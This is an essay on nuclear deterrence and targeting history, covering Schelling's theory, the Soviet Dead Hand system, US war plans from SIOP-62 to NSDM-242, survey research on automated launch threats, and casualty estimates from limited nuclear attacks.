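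That uncertainty can itself be a threat. A government may be unable to convince anyone that it would deliberately start a nuclear war over a distant city, but it can more easily convince them that a crisis might get out of control through a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread order. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. It can work even if nobody believes the leader would choose war, because the leader doesn't fully control the final decision.

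Suppose a government that ignores a threat would gain 1 if no war followed and lose X if one did. It does better to give in if the chance of war is greater than 1/(1 + X). When X is 99, any chance above 1 per cent is enough.

The threat also endangers the side making it. In one of Schelling's examples, a driver picks up a hitchhiker who pulls out a gun. The driver accelerates to a dangerous speed and tells him to throw the gun out of the window. The threat is believable because the car may crash whether or not the driver wants it to, but it may also crash before the hitchhiker can obey.

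Limited war can work the same way. Western troops in Europe might have been too weak to stop a Soviet invasion, but fighting them would have created a risk of nuclear war that neither side could fully control. If Moscow had got away with a small attack, it would have learned very little about the risk of launching another.

Governments can also delegate the decision to use nuclear weapons. A general in the field may be, or at least seem, more willing than a president to use them, and he may survive an attack on the capital. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Delegation makes a launch order more likely when one is warranted, but also when one isn't.

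### Perimeter

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand, a partly automatic system for retaliating after its leaders were dead. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could no longer communicate with the leadership, it gave launch authority to a small crew in a protected bunker. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), three officers there would fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and trigger the launch of all remaining missiles.

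It's uncertain whether Perimeter ever fully entered service. West Hawaii Today (2012) reported that Colonel Valery Yarynich, who was responsible for getting it to work, succeeded, and that it went on combat duty in 1985. But *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) mentions former Soviet officials who said that it never became operational. The first account is probably better because it gives a name and a year, though outsiders can't easily check memories of a secret programme. Some reports suggest that the system still exists.

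Perimeter dealt mainly with the danger that nobody would be left to give the order to retaliate. It did much less to prevent survivors from refusing, since the officers in the bunker still had to act. It was also a strange deterrent, because the Soviet government kept it secret from the Americans it was meant to frighten. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the president's adviser complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if it is kept secret.

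In a *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another man who knew the system gave a different explanation, claiming that the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A commander who sees an unclear warning may want to launch at once, in case he can't later. If he is sure that retaliation will happen even after his death, he can wait. This would work without telling the enemy anything, so it fits the secrecy better than deterrence does, but the explanation also flatters the people who built the system.

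Waiting is safer only if the system doesn't make mistakes. RAND later listed three ways a nuclear war could begin inadvertently: Dead Hand could falsely indicate an attack, an ordinary early warning system could raise a false alarm, or a conventional war near Russia could escalate.

### An experiment on automated threats

A computer that could launch weapons without any human decision would be more automated than Perimeter. It would retaliate even if doing so was pointless or suicidal, unless somebody had programmed it not to. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether such automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing.

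In one experiment, participants in Britain imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Some participants read that Putin would decide whether to launch. Others read that an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on.

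In the first study, of 800 members of the public, people who read about the automated system rated the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the others did, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with about 11 per cent of the others. In a second study, of roughly 1,060 people, the wording was milder. Participants again found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

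The third study, of 117 members of Parliament, gave almost the opposite pattern. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated, but they were about nine points less likely to support defying Putin when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

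These results give some support to the idea that automation makes threats more effective, but they don't settle how it would. Participants learned from their own side's intelligence agencies that the system was real and active, while an actual government would have to find some way to prove this to an enemy. The imagined threat also protected an invasion, so the experiment did not test whether people expect a destroyed country to retaliate, and a stable balance depends on that expectation.

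Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building automatic launch systems. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. An automatic launcher connected to the same sensors would have responded to the report without anyone judging whether it was false.

### Small wars under a stable balance

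If neither side can win by striking first, each may feel safer about starting a smaller conflict. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. The more confident two countries are that neither will start an all-out nuclear war, the less the fear of one discourages them from fighting at lower levels. Pakistan, for instance, sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir in 1999, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result.

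In Schelling's account of limited war, every small war between nuclear powers carries some risk of a large one, and how much that risk deters depends on its size. Suppose a government values a piece of territory at 1 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If seizing the territory carries a 0.5 per cent risk of nuclear war, the expected loss is 5 and the government should leave it alone. If safer weapons and better communications cut the risk to 0.05 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and the attack looks worthwhile.

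A government could try to prevent small attacks by threatening all-out retaliation for any attack. Schelling pointed out that an enemy who believed this threat but had decided to attack anyway would have every reason to begin with a full first strike.

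## Which plans aimed at cities, from 1940 to the present

In 1960, American officers were finishing a war plan that targeted airfields, command centres and cities together. Governments' statements about their targets often differed from their planners' documents, and neither reliably indicates how many people would have died, because some attacks on purely military targets would have killed tens of millions of civilians.

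### Before and after Hiroshima

Air forces had theories about frightening civilians before the atomic bomb existed. In 1940 Major Muir Fairchild told students at the American Air Corps Tactical School that bombing an enemy's economy should make civilians afraid enough for themselves and their families to force their government to give in. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that obtains and publishes secret government papers, sees his lecture as a likely source of later nuclear targeting.

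In February 1942, Britain's Air Ministry ordered its bombers to aim chiefly at the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. The United States usually described its targets as factories and railways, but in March 1945 its bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed about 100,000 people.

At the end of May 1945, the committee advising on the atomic bomb agreed that the best target would be a war plant that employed many workers and was closely surrounded by their houses. President Truman told the public that Hiroshima was a military base, but the crew had aimed at a bridge in the middle of the city. By the end of the year, the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, most of them civilians.

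After World War II, American planners assigned bombs to industrial and military sites in the Soviet Union, many of them in or near cities. Henry Rowen, a former president of RAND, recalled that the planners regarded the civilian deaths the bombing would cause as "a plus, not a minus". His account appears in the introduction to Sokolski's *Getting MAD* (2004), a collection on the history of mutual assured destruction.

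### The 1956 target list

In June 1956 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's long-range bombers, produced a study of the bombs it would need in 1959. The study ranked more than 1,100 airfields and 1,200 cities as targets, from East Germany to China. SAC had once put Soviet industry first, but its top priority was now to destroy Soviet bombers before they could attack.

SAC planned to hit the airfields with hydrogen bombs of 1.7 to 9 megatons, exploding them at ground level to increase the blast damage. This would also have spread fallout over civilians and friendly troops. The planners accepted this because winning the air battle was "paramount to all other considerations".

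If the war continued, SAC would move on to the "systematic destruction" of cities with atomic bombs of up to 160 kilotons. It marked 179 aiming points in and around Moscow, 145 for Leningrad and 91 for East Berlin. The Moscow aiming points included rail yards, machine-tool factories and a penicillin plant. Every city also had an entry in category 275, "population".

The study doesn't explain why it listed people separately. Air force leaders accepted enormous civilian losses around military targets, but their rules excluded intentional attacks on civilians. The National Security Archive also points out that the study was not a final war plan. SAC planners used it to nominate targets and request weapons, and censors have removed the number of bombs for each target. The study is good evidence that the planners thought of city residents as a target, but it can't show that any crew had orders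 to bomb them.

### SIOP-62

In November 1958 officials showed President Eisenhower a study of retaliation that put one weapon on every Soviet city with more than 25,000 people. According to *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004), Eisenhower thought there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure, and he ordered a comparison of sets of targets. The new study favoured an "optimum mix" of military and urban targets. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, noted that the study's definition of "prevailing" meant killing over a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese.

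The first Single Integrated Operational Plan, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961 and combined the nuclear forces of the air force, navy and army. The American command in the Pacific, CINCPAC (1961), copied the plan's official aims into its own orders. The aims were to destroy the communist countries' nuclear forces and main control centres, and enough of their cities "to paralyze the economy".

Burr describes two versions of the attack. Forces on high alert would have retaliated after a Soviet strike, or the full force could have struck first if intelligence warned of an imminent Soviet attack. *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), a post on the Archive's blog, Unredacted, adds June 1961 estimates from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. The last row of the table comes from the historian Fred Kaplan, who had seen navy files on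 the plan.

| | Alert force | Full force |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1,706 | more than 3,200 |
| Targets | 725 | 1,060 |
| Cities attacked, according to the Joint Chiefs | 199 | 295 |
| Soviet deaths, according to the Joint Chiefs | about 80 million | about 108 million |
| Soviet and Chinese deaths, according to Kaplan | 175 million | 285 million |

These figures are not exact. The Joint Chiefs described 108 million as 54 per cent of 217 million Soviet citizens, but it is 50 per cent. They expected the full force to kill another 104 million people in China, so their total was still more than 70 million below Kaplan's. Another record, which may have counted targets differently, lists only 151 urban-industrial targets, 130 of which the alert force would have attacked. The planners also judged damage mainly by blast and paid little attention to fire, so the real toll would probably have been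 higher.

The planners needed so many weapons partly because they wanted to be nearly certain of destroying their targets. By the arithmetic of Schelling's missile duel, raising the chance of destroying a target from 90 to 99 per cent doubles the number of weapons needed, while lowering it to 70 per cent cuts the number almost by half. Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, gave the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, the same two ratios in February 1961. For 202 aiming points the planners sought a 97 per cent chance, which takes about 50 per cent more weapons than a 90 per cent chance. They would have assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a city like Nagasaki, which the Americans had destroyed with a single 22-kiloton weapon.

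Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, complained that the planners counted a weapon that missed its target as causing no damage, although "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". The attack would not have made America safe. The Joint Chiefs told the White House that even a first strike would severely damage only about 42 per cent of Soviet long-range forces.

The American nuclear war plan included targets in China even if China was not in the war. When General David Shoup, the head of the Marines, asked whether the United States could leave those targets out, SAC's commander, Thomas Power, reportedly said he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would ruin the plan. Shoup answered that a plan that killed millions of Chinese "when it isn't even their war" was not a good one. A full attack would also have caused about 2.6 million casualties in Poland, because it had Soviet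 air defences.

By late 1962 planners had divided the SIOP into five options. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) describes a June 1964 review of them. Only the fifth option, a retaliatory one, added cities to the military targets. A president could also now spare China. The Joint Staff hoped that keeping cities separate from military targets might encourage the Soviet Union to spare American cities, an idea McNamara had presented in a 1962 speech.

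The options were less selective than they sound, since even the smallest, in 1969, used about 1,750 weapons. Separate instructions from 1964 covered a surprise attack in which commanders could not reach the president or his successors. Until 1968, these instructions called for retaliation against the whole communist bloc except Yugoslavia, even if only one country had attacked.

### McNamara's assured destruction standard

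To decide how many weapons were enough, McNamara adopted the standard of assured destruction, the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after it had struck first. The usual version of the standard is the destruction of 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* takes those figures from a 1971 book by two of McNamara's former analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who called them a "judgment" that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted.

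The figures changed during the 1960s. In November 1963 the standard was the destruction of 150 Soviet cities, 30 per cent of the population (68 million people) and half of industry. A year later McNamara proposed a quarter of the population (55 million people) and more than two-thirds of industry in a secret memorandum to President Johnson, the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. He admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter an attack, but he assumed that this much would be intolerable to any industrial country.

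He had better evidence about what additional weapons would achieve. The memorandum gave estimates of the results of exploding one-megaton warheads over Soviet cities, assuming a population of 240 million with little protection from fallout. The last column of the table is calculated from the memorandum's figures.

| Warheads delivered | Deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per additional warhead |
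|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 10% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 million | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 million | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 million | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 45% | 79% | 37,500 |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 49% | 80% | 22,500 |

Each additional warhead does less damage because planners target the largest cities first. Beyond about 850 warheads, they would have been targeting towns of fewer than 20,000 people. McNamara's 1964 standard required between 200 and 400 warheads, near the point where adding more would have caused almost no further industrial damage. The standard therefore probably reflects the distribution of Soviet cities at least as much as any knowledge of what Soviet leaders feared.

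The standard was also useful in budget arguments. The air force wanted thousands of Minuteman missiles, and Rowen recalls that assured destruction helped McNamara refuse. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson*, Johnson's budget director, Kermit Gordon, cited the 1963 figures when he questioned whether the country needed more than the 950 Minutemen it had already approved.

In public, McNamara described the same capability as the basis of deterrence. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, he said the United States had to be able to absorb an all-out attack and still destroy the attacker's society. A listener could easily have concluded that American missiles were aimed mainly at cities.

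The war plans still gave priority to military targets, because assured destruction was a measure of what the forces could do rather than a plan for using them. In his memorandum, McNamara calculated that the missiles already approved, if all were aimed at cities, could kill 105 million Soviet citizens after a Soviet first strike. But he thought it would be a mistake to use every weapon this way, because after the first few hundred warheads, others could save more American lives by destroying Soviet bombers and missiles still on the ground.

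In the 1964 review, the Joint Staff reserved the forces most likely to survive, apparently the missile submarines, for attacks on cities. Faster missiles would attack bomber bases and missile sites. The staff also discussed using "population loss as the primary yardstick" for measuring the destruction of an enemy society, but it isn't known whether they put this into the plan. The measure was hard to apply to China, where killing 30 per cent of the people, or 212 million, would have taken an "exorbitant" effort because 84 per cent lived in the countryside. The staff suggested aiming at 30 cities instead.

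Attacking only military targets might have spared fewer people than the term "military targets" suggests. A 1962 estimate put Soviet deaths at 70 million if the United States attacked both cities and military targets, and 55 million if it attacked only military targets, using ground bursts. McNamara's memorandum also predicted that if missiles had already hit the main cities, fallout from bombers' attacks on military targets would kill about as many people as bombing the remaining cities.

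### What is known of Soviet targeting

Historians have no Soviet target list comparable to the American ones. The National Security Archive says that a first strike was never part of Soviet doctrine. Some officers wanted to be able to strike pre-emptively, but Alexei Kosygin, then a deputy premier, rejected the idea. In another posting, the Archive says that each side considered a pre-emptive option essential. Both accounts can be true if Soviet officers planned for something that some political leaders opposed.

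In 2005 Poland released the map of a 1979 Soviet-bloc exercise that simulated a war in Europe after a NATO nuclear attack. The map showed Soviet strikes on cities including Munich and Vienna, the capital of neutral Austria. An exercise is weak evidence of actual orders, and this one doesn't show what Soviet long-range missiles were aimed at in the United States.

The Soviet Union never accepted that leaving its people exposed to attack was desirable. Rowen notes that it built air defences, civil defences and a missile defence around Moscow, and kept developing missiles long after American theory implied that it should stop. Soviet missiles still threatened American cities, but the Soviet government had not agreed to the exchange of hostages that Schelling described.

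Most estimates of a Soviet attack came from American analysts. In July 1961, they briefed President Kennedy on a hypothetical surprise attack that would begin with missile strikes on bomber bases and kill 48 to 71 million Americans outright, according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014). The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) estimated that 75 million Americans would die if the Soviet Union attacked cities and military targets, and 56 million if it used ground bursts against military targets alone.

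Americans were more vulnerable as hostages than Soviet citizens because a larger share of them lived in large cities. In his memorandum, McNamara expected the ten largest American cities to hold about 25 per cent of the country's population by 1970, compared with about 8 per cent for the Soviet Union. He estimated that a hundred Soviet warheads of ten megatons each would kill 88 million Americans. The size of the warheads partly explained that number, but he thought the concentration of people mattered more.

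### Britain, France and China

A country with a few dozen missiles can threaten a large opponent's cities but not its nuclear forces, so the smaller nuclear powers relied on threats to cities more openly than the United States did.

Britain planned for the possibility of having to retaliate without American help. British officials decided that their nuclear force should be able to destroy Moscow, because they reasoned that the Soviet state was so centralised that its leaders would not risk losing the capital. This requirement became known as the Moscow criterion. It was expensive to meet because Moscow was the only Soviet city with a working missile defence. Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a secret project that gave its submarine missiles decoys and protected warheads to get through that defence. Chevaline entered service in 1982.

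In 1980 the British government said that it aimed to threaten "key aspects of Soviet state power". The ministries and command posts were in Moscow, so this was still a threat to a city of about eight million people, although the wording sounds more discriminating.

French strategists called their approach deterrence of the strong by the weak. France could never hurt the Soviet Union as badly as the Soviet Union could hurt France, but they argued that France only had to make the expected damage from retaliation larger than the expected gain from conquering France. That gain was much smaller than the gain from defeating the United States, so destroying a few cities might be enough. The argument depended on enough French weapons surviving a Soviet attack and on Moscow believing that a French president would use them.

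Early French missiles were too inaccurate to hit much besides cities. More recently, French presidents have spoken of striking an enemy's centres of power, which Emmanuel Macron described in 2020 as its political, economic and military nerve centres. Many of these are in cities, so the new wording changes the stated purpose of an attack more than the likely number of deaths.

China tested its first bomb in 1964 and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Its early forces could hardly threaten the United States. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, a budget paper from the mid-1960s, noted that China's one missile submarine would need 40 to 45 days to reach America, which would give the US Navy time to sink it. China deployed its first missile able to reach the whole continental United States in the early 1980s, and for many years it had only about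 twenty.

The Chinese government says very little about its targets. China's missiles were too few and too inaccurate to be useful against a thousand American silos, so cities were almost certainly their main targets. Sokolski wrote in 2004 that China still believed its security depended on holding enemy cities at risk. He also interpreted American advice to India and Pakistan to keep their arsenals small as meaning that they should target only each other's major cities.

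China's stockpile has roughly tripled since 2020, when the Pentagon put it in the low 200s, and China now has more choices about how to use it. It may have built its new silo-based missiles mainly so that some would survive an American attack, or it may also want the option of attacking military targets. The number of warheads doesn't show which, because either purpose would require more of them.

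### Present policy and the dispute over it

In the 1970s, American officials stopped describing Soviet deaths as their measure of success. Under the nuclear employment policy of 1974, which followed a presidential order for more limited options, planners were not to target civilians "per se" or choose residential buildings as objectives. They were still to target resources that the Soviet Union would need for its recovery after a war, many of them in cities.

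In June 2013 the Obama administration told Congress that the United States would not intentionally target civilian populations or civilian objects. It said American strategy did not rely on threatening cities and would keep significant counterforce capabilities. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review made a similar pledge, but its wording was that the United States would not intentionally target civilians in violation of the law of armed conflict. Guidance that Biden approved in 2024 told planners to prepare to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time.

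In these statements, "intentionally" describes a planner's purpose. A planner could still aim at a command bunker or an arms factory in a city and expect thousands of people nearby to die, provided that officials judged the deaths acceptable under the law of war. The target lists are secret, so outsiders can't check how officials make that judgement. Russian and Chinese leaders also know that a warhead assigned to a missile silo could destroy a city instead. The people of Moscow can therefore remain hostages even if no American plan lists them as targets.

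In *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for "Tripolar" Deterrence*, Payne (2023) argues that deliberately threatening cities would be a mistake. He thinks authoritarian leaders care most about their own power and would doubt, as de Gaulle did, that the United States would risk its own cities for an ally. He also considers such attacks illegal and immoral. A smaller arsenal might save money, but he thinks a war it failed to deter would cost far more.

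The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press took the other side in an Atlantic Council paper, also in 2023, and recommended adding populations to American deterrence planning. In Payne's summary of the case for city targeting, cities are few and easy to hit, so the United States would not need more warheads every time Russia or China built another missile. Threatening an opponent's nuclear forces may also frighten it into firing first. Payne replies that the United States neither seeks nor could achieve the ability to disarm Russia or China. He adds that deterrence has held for decades under the present policy, though he concedes that this does not prove the policy is safe.

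Defenders of city targeting say that attacks on military sites would kill a comparable number of people because so many sites are near cities. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky made this argument in a 1973 article that called Americans and Russians mutual hostages. Payne says that decades of careful studies contradict it.

Official estimates support both sides. The 1962 figures suggest that sparing cities would have reduced deaths by only about a quarter. But McNamara later calculated that a Soviet attack in 1971 on military targets and cities would kill 30 to 45 per cent of Americans, while one that spared cities would kill only 3 to 5 per cent. The two calculations covered different forces in different years, and the earlier one assumed ground bursts, which produce more fallout. Payne is probably right about attacks that use smaller warheads, avoid ground bursts and leave out targets near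 cities. His argument is much weaker for a large attack on silos, because attackers often choose ground bursts to destroy them.

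## Sparing cities during a war to keep the threat against them

A government may leave enemy cities out of its first attack to kill fewer people, to have something left to threaten, or both. A hostage gives the captor influence only while the hostage is alive, so a country that destroyed every enemy city on the first day of a war would lose its main means of making the enemy stop.

Thomas Schelling developed this argument in a later chapter of *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's blog post *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic, noisy* (2026) quotes at length. He traced it to Archidamus, a king of Sparta, who advised his countrymen about 2,400 years ago to leave Athenian land unharmed for as long as possible. Archidamus reasoned that the Athenians might give way while they still had something to lose, but would be much harder to deal with once they were desperate.

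Blockades and conventional bombing hurt people slowly, so a country that held back lost time. A nuclear power can destroy a city today or two days from now, and waiting makes little difference to the enemy's military strength.

### Fighting the missiles first

Schelling insisted that attacking weapons and sparing cities were separate ideas. A country attacks the enemy's missiles to protect its own cities, and it spares the enemy's cities so that it can still threaten to destroy them.

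Strategists often imagined a war in two stages. Each side would first try to disarm the other, until one ran out of missiles or of targets worth a missile. The side with more missiles left would then threaten the other's cities, and the weaker side would give in. Schelling doubted that it would be so simple. A country with 300 missiles left and a country with 100 could each destroy the other's cities, so the first stage might kill a great many people without settling anything, and the serious bargaining would begin only afterward.

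The first stage could also undermine the second. A threat against cities works only if enemy leaders notice which targets are still standing and keep control of their own forces, and hundreds of explosions on missile bases would make both harder. The leaders might also fire the missiles with which they threatened the attacker's cities before they lost them. Schelling thought that if an enemy was certain to fire everything anyway, the attacker should destroy his weapons as fast as possible. But if the enemy would rather pause, and would fire only to avoid losing his missiles, attacking them would provoke the launch it was meant to prevent.

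Ending a war also requires someone who can surrender. Schelling recalls in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) that in 1945 the United States wanted a Japanese government that could order soldiers on the Pacific islands to stop fighting. Destroying an enemy's command centres might disorganise his first attacks, but it might also leave nobody who could end the war. Schelling called this "a genuine dilemma" and did not claim to solve it.

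Even two governments that wanted to end the war might find it difficult. Bombers in the air keep burning fuel, and if they land they may be easier to destroy than before. To get better terms, a losing country might need to convince the enemy that it had hidden missiles. It might then need to convince the enemy that it had none in order to carry out those terms. Schelling thought the most likely ending was a crude ceasefire, perhaps just a pause that neither side broke.

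### McNamara at Ann Arbor

The American government had taken up part of this idea several years before Schelling's book. Analysts at RAND had been arguing against the popular theory that a small force aimed at cities was enough. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* asked, "Should we target cities or military forces?" The RAND analyst William Kaufmann briefed Robert McNamara on sparing cities early in 1961 and later helped with the speech that made the idea public.

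McNamara (1962) said in *The No-Cities Doctrine*, a speech at the University of Michigan, that the main targets in a nuclear war should be the enemy's forces, not his civilians. The United States would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet society "if driven to it", giving Soviet leaders a strong reason to spare American cities. Like any hostages, Soviet citizens had to be safe as long as their government did so.

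The plan required one government to control all Western nuclear weapons. If the Americans were sparing Moscow and the French destroyed it, the Soviet Union would have little reason to go on sparing New York. McNamara therefore criticized small national nuclear forces, which he called dangerous, expensive and unconvincing as a deterrent. Using one against a great power's cities would be suicidal, he said, and a great power that expected such an attack might strike first.

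According to Schelling, the French accused McNamara of choosing the doctrine of sparing cities because it was incompatible with their own nuclear force. Peace campaigners said he was making war acceptable, and some military hard-liners said he was making it look too mild to frighten the Soviets. Soviet leaders ridiculed restraint. Schelling suspected that they would reconsider on the brink of war, since threatening unlimited retaliation in peacetime would not commit them to it. That is plausible, but leaders who really did reject restraint would have ridiculed it too.

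A more damaging objection was that the doctrine suited the stronger side but depended on the weaker side's cooperation. In 1962 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States. If it had fired them at American bases, it would have had few left to threaten cities when the bargaining began.

The speech caused a furor, and McNamara soon played down its central idea, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011). Cost was probably one reason, since the doctrine helped the air force ask for more missiles. A large force aimed at Soviet missiles could also look like preparation for a first strike. But the city-sparing options stayed in the war plan.

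### One city for another

Suppose that two countries both want a province, and each can still destroy all the other's cities. Each values the province at V = 3, meaning that it would give up three ordinary cities to have it. Every day, unless one gives in, each country destroys one of the other's cities. Let h be the chance, as one government sees it, that the other will give in today. Let c be the value of the city it will lose if the other doesn't. Holding out for one more day is better than giving in when hV is greater than (1 − h)c, which means

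h > c/(V + c).

If the next city is an ordinary one, c is 1 and the government should hold out as long as it thinks its chance of winning that day is above 25 per cent. The formula leaves out the cities already lost, so a government that has lost five cities over a province worth three faces the same choice on the sixth day as on the first. If each government really has a 25 per cent chance of giving in on any day, there is about an 18 per cent chance that both lose at least three cities, the whole value of the province, before either gives in.

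The exchange can stop if the remaining cities matter more than those already destroyed. If the next target is a capital worth 9, the government needs more than a 75 per cent chance of winning to hold out. The exchange can also stop if both governments accept that they are even. In the novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), American bombers destroy Moscow by accident, and the president has New York destroyed to persuade the Soviets not to start a general war.

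But governments may disagree about which targets count as cities. One country destroys a naval port and calls it a military target. The other counts it as a city and destroys a larger one inland in return. The first then thinks it is entitled to destroy another. The killing also continues if the leaders who might have given in are dead and the enemy does not know it.

Schelling compared a war in which each side holds the other's cities hostage to two parents who have each kidnapped the other's children. He thought "no straightforward analysis" could show which children would get hurt or who would give in. People might find such a war more repellent than massive retaliation because somebody has to calculate the cruelty, but Schelling thought destroying everything at once was no less cruel and served no purpose.

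### Limited options under Nixon

The size of the war plan startled President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, when they saw it in January 1969. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) takes its title from Kissinger, who called having no other choice "the height of immorality". By 1971, even the option that attacked only nuclear forces and command centres outside cities would have used about 3,200 bombs and warheads.

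Kissinger wanted attack options small enough for a president to threaten believably. In *Nuclear Policy*, a memorandum to Nixon, he argued that it was increasingly irrational to think the United States could win an almost unlimited nuclear exchange, because the Soviet Union could now destroy the United States even after an American first strike. He proposed limited attacks with clear boundaries, meant to end a war at the lowest possible level. Nixon approved the proposal on 17 January 1974 in National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242). The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, had revealed the change a week earlier, according to FAS's *Counterforce Ten Years Later*.

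In April Schlesinger issued detailed guidance that turned Schelling's idea into official policy, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974). Planners were to leave some valuable targets "hostage" and reserve weapons that could still destroy them after a long conflict. They also had to give the president a way to spare both the highest Soviet commanders and the sensors those commanders would need to see what kind of attack was under way.

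The same instructions listed those command centres and sensors as possible targets in an attack on Soviet nuclear forces. The president could withhold those strikes, but would have to decide at the time whether to blind the Soviet leaders or keep them able to negotiate. If escalation got out of control, planners were to try to destroy the Soviet political leadership.

Payne, who opposes threatening cities, thinks this policy was a lasting achievement. Payne and Costlow (2023) argue in *Back to the Future* that every later administration accepted the policy's basic framework. But populations remained hostages despite the limited options. In a debate described in the Congressional Record, Panofsky said that presidents already had alternatives to massive retaliation, and that no technology or strategy could end the hostage relationship.

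### How many people a "limited" attack would kill

If an attack that spares cities still kills millions of people, the enemy may not notice that its cities were spared. In March 1974 Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee that a Soviet attack on American military targets might kill "hundreds of thousands" of civilians, compared with tens or hundreds of millions in an all-out war. Several senators doubted the estimate. In September he returned with an estimate of about 800,000 deaths if the Soviet Union fired a one-megaton warhead at each of the 1,054 American missile silos.

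The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's questions led to a review by the Office of Technology Assessment. The physicists Drell and von Hippel (1976) describe the review and its aftermath in *Limited Nuclear War*. Drell served on the review panel, which reported in February 1975 that the estimate was much too low and that the attack it assumed was evidently not designed to destroy as many missiles as possible. That July the Pentagon made a new estimate, which assumed heavier attacks and somewhat poorer shelter. The last column of the table is based on those figures.

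| Soviet attack | American deaths | Silo missiles destroyed | Silo missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 550-kiloton warheads at each silo | 5.6 million | 42% | about 610 |
| Two three-megaton warheads at each silo | 18.3 million | 80% | about 210 |
| Two one-megaton warheads at each silo, plus attacks on bomber and submarine bases | 16.3 million | 57% | about 450 |

Most of these people would have died from fallout. The Pentagon found that exploding the warheads at ground level could cause four times as many fallout deaths as exploding them in the air, and that one attack would cause three times as many casualties in typical March winds as in June winds. Drell and von Hippel calculated the effects of an attack on the 150 silos around Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. With a 20-mile-an-hour wind, the fallout would have been deadly even to people indoors as far away as the Illinois-Indiana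 border. With a 60-mile-an-hour wind, it would have reached Virginia.

The Pentagon had also assumed that about 60 per cent of Americans would reach the best shelter in their area and that people would stay sheltered for 30 days. Halving the assumed protection raised the estimated deaths by more than half. The Pentagon's estimates left out later cancers and the collapse of food supplies and medical care.

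Bases near cities made it harder to spare the cities. The Pentagon expected the blast from a one-megaton warhead to kill 50,000 to 100,000 people at some shipyards, submarine bases and command centres. American planners had the same difficulty with Soviet targets. According to Burr, they put Soviet nuclear weapons inside urban areas in the same category as urban industry, so an attack that spared cities had to spare those weapons too.

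Drell and von Hippel concluded that an attack could cause fairly few deaths or do serious military damage, but not both. The figures support their conclusion and refute Schlesinger's claim that massive civilian deaths were unlikely. They do less damage to Schelling's argument, because more than 90 per cent of Americans would have survived even the deadliest of these attacks, at least at first, and the Soviet Union could still have threatened them. But an American president might not have recognised the attack as restraint. Fallout takes hours to come down and radiation sickness takes weeks to kill, so he would have had to choose his reply long before anyone could count the dead.

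### Control, and the other side's rules

General Richard Yudkin of the air force, who worked with RAND on studies of limited attacks, admitted in 1969 that the first nuclear explosions would increase the pressure for an all-out attack, but he believed the pressure against it would remain stronger in both countries.

A Pentagon study begun that year was more pessimistic. According to a later summary quoted by Burr, the United States could carry out a planned attack well, but its command centres were inadequate for a limited war. The Pentagon centre and its backup at Fort Ritchie, Maryland, were both unlikely to survive, and the airborne command post had limited equipment. The president could therefore start a large attack more reliably than he could manage a small one over several days.

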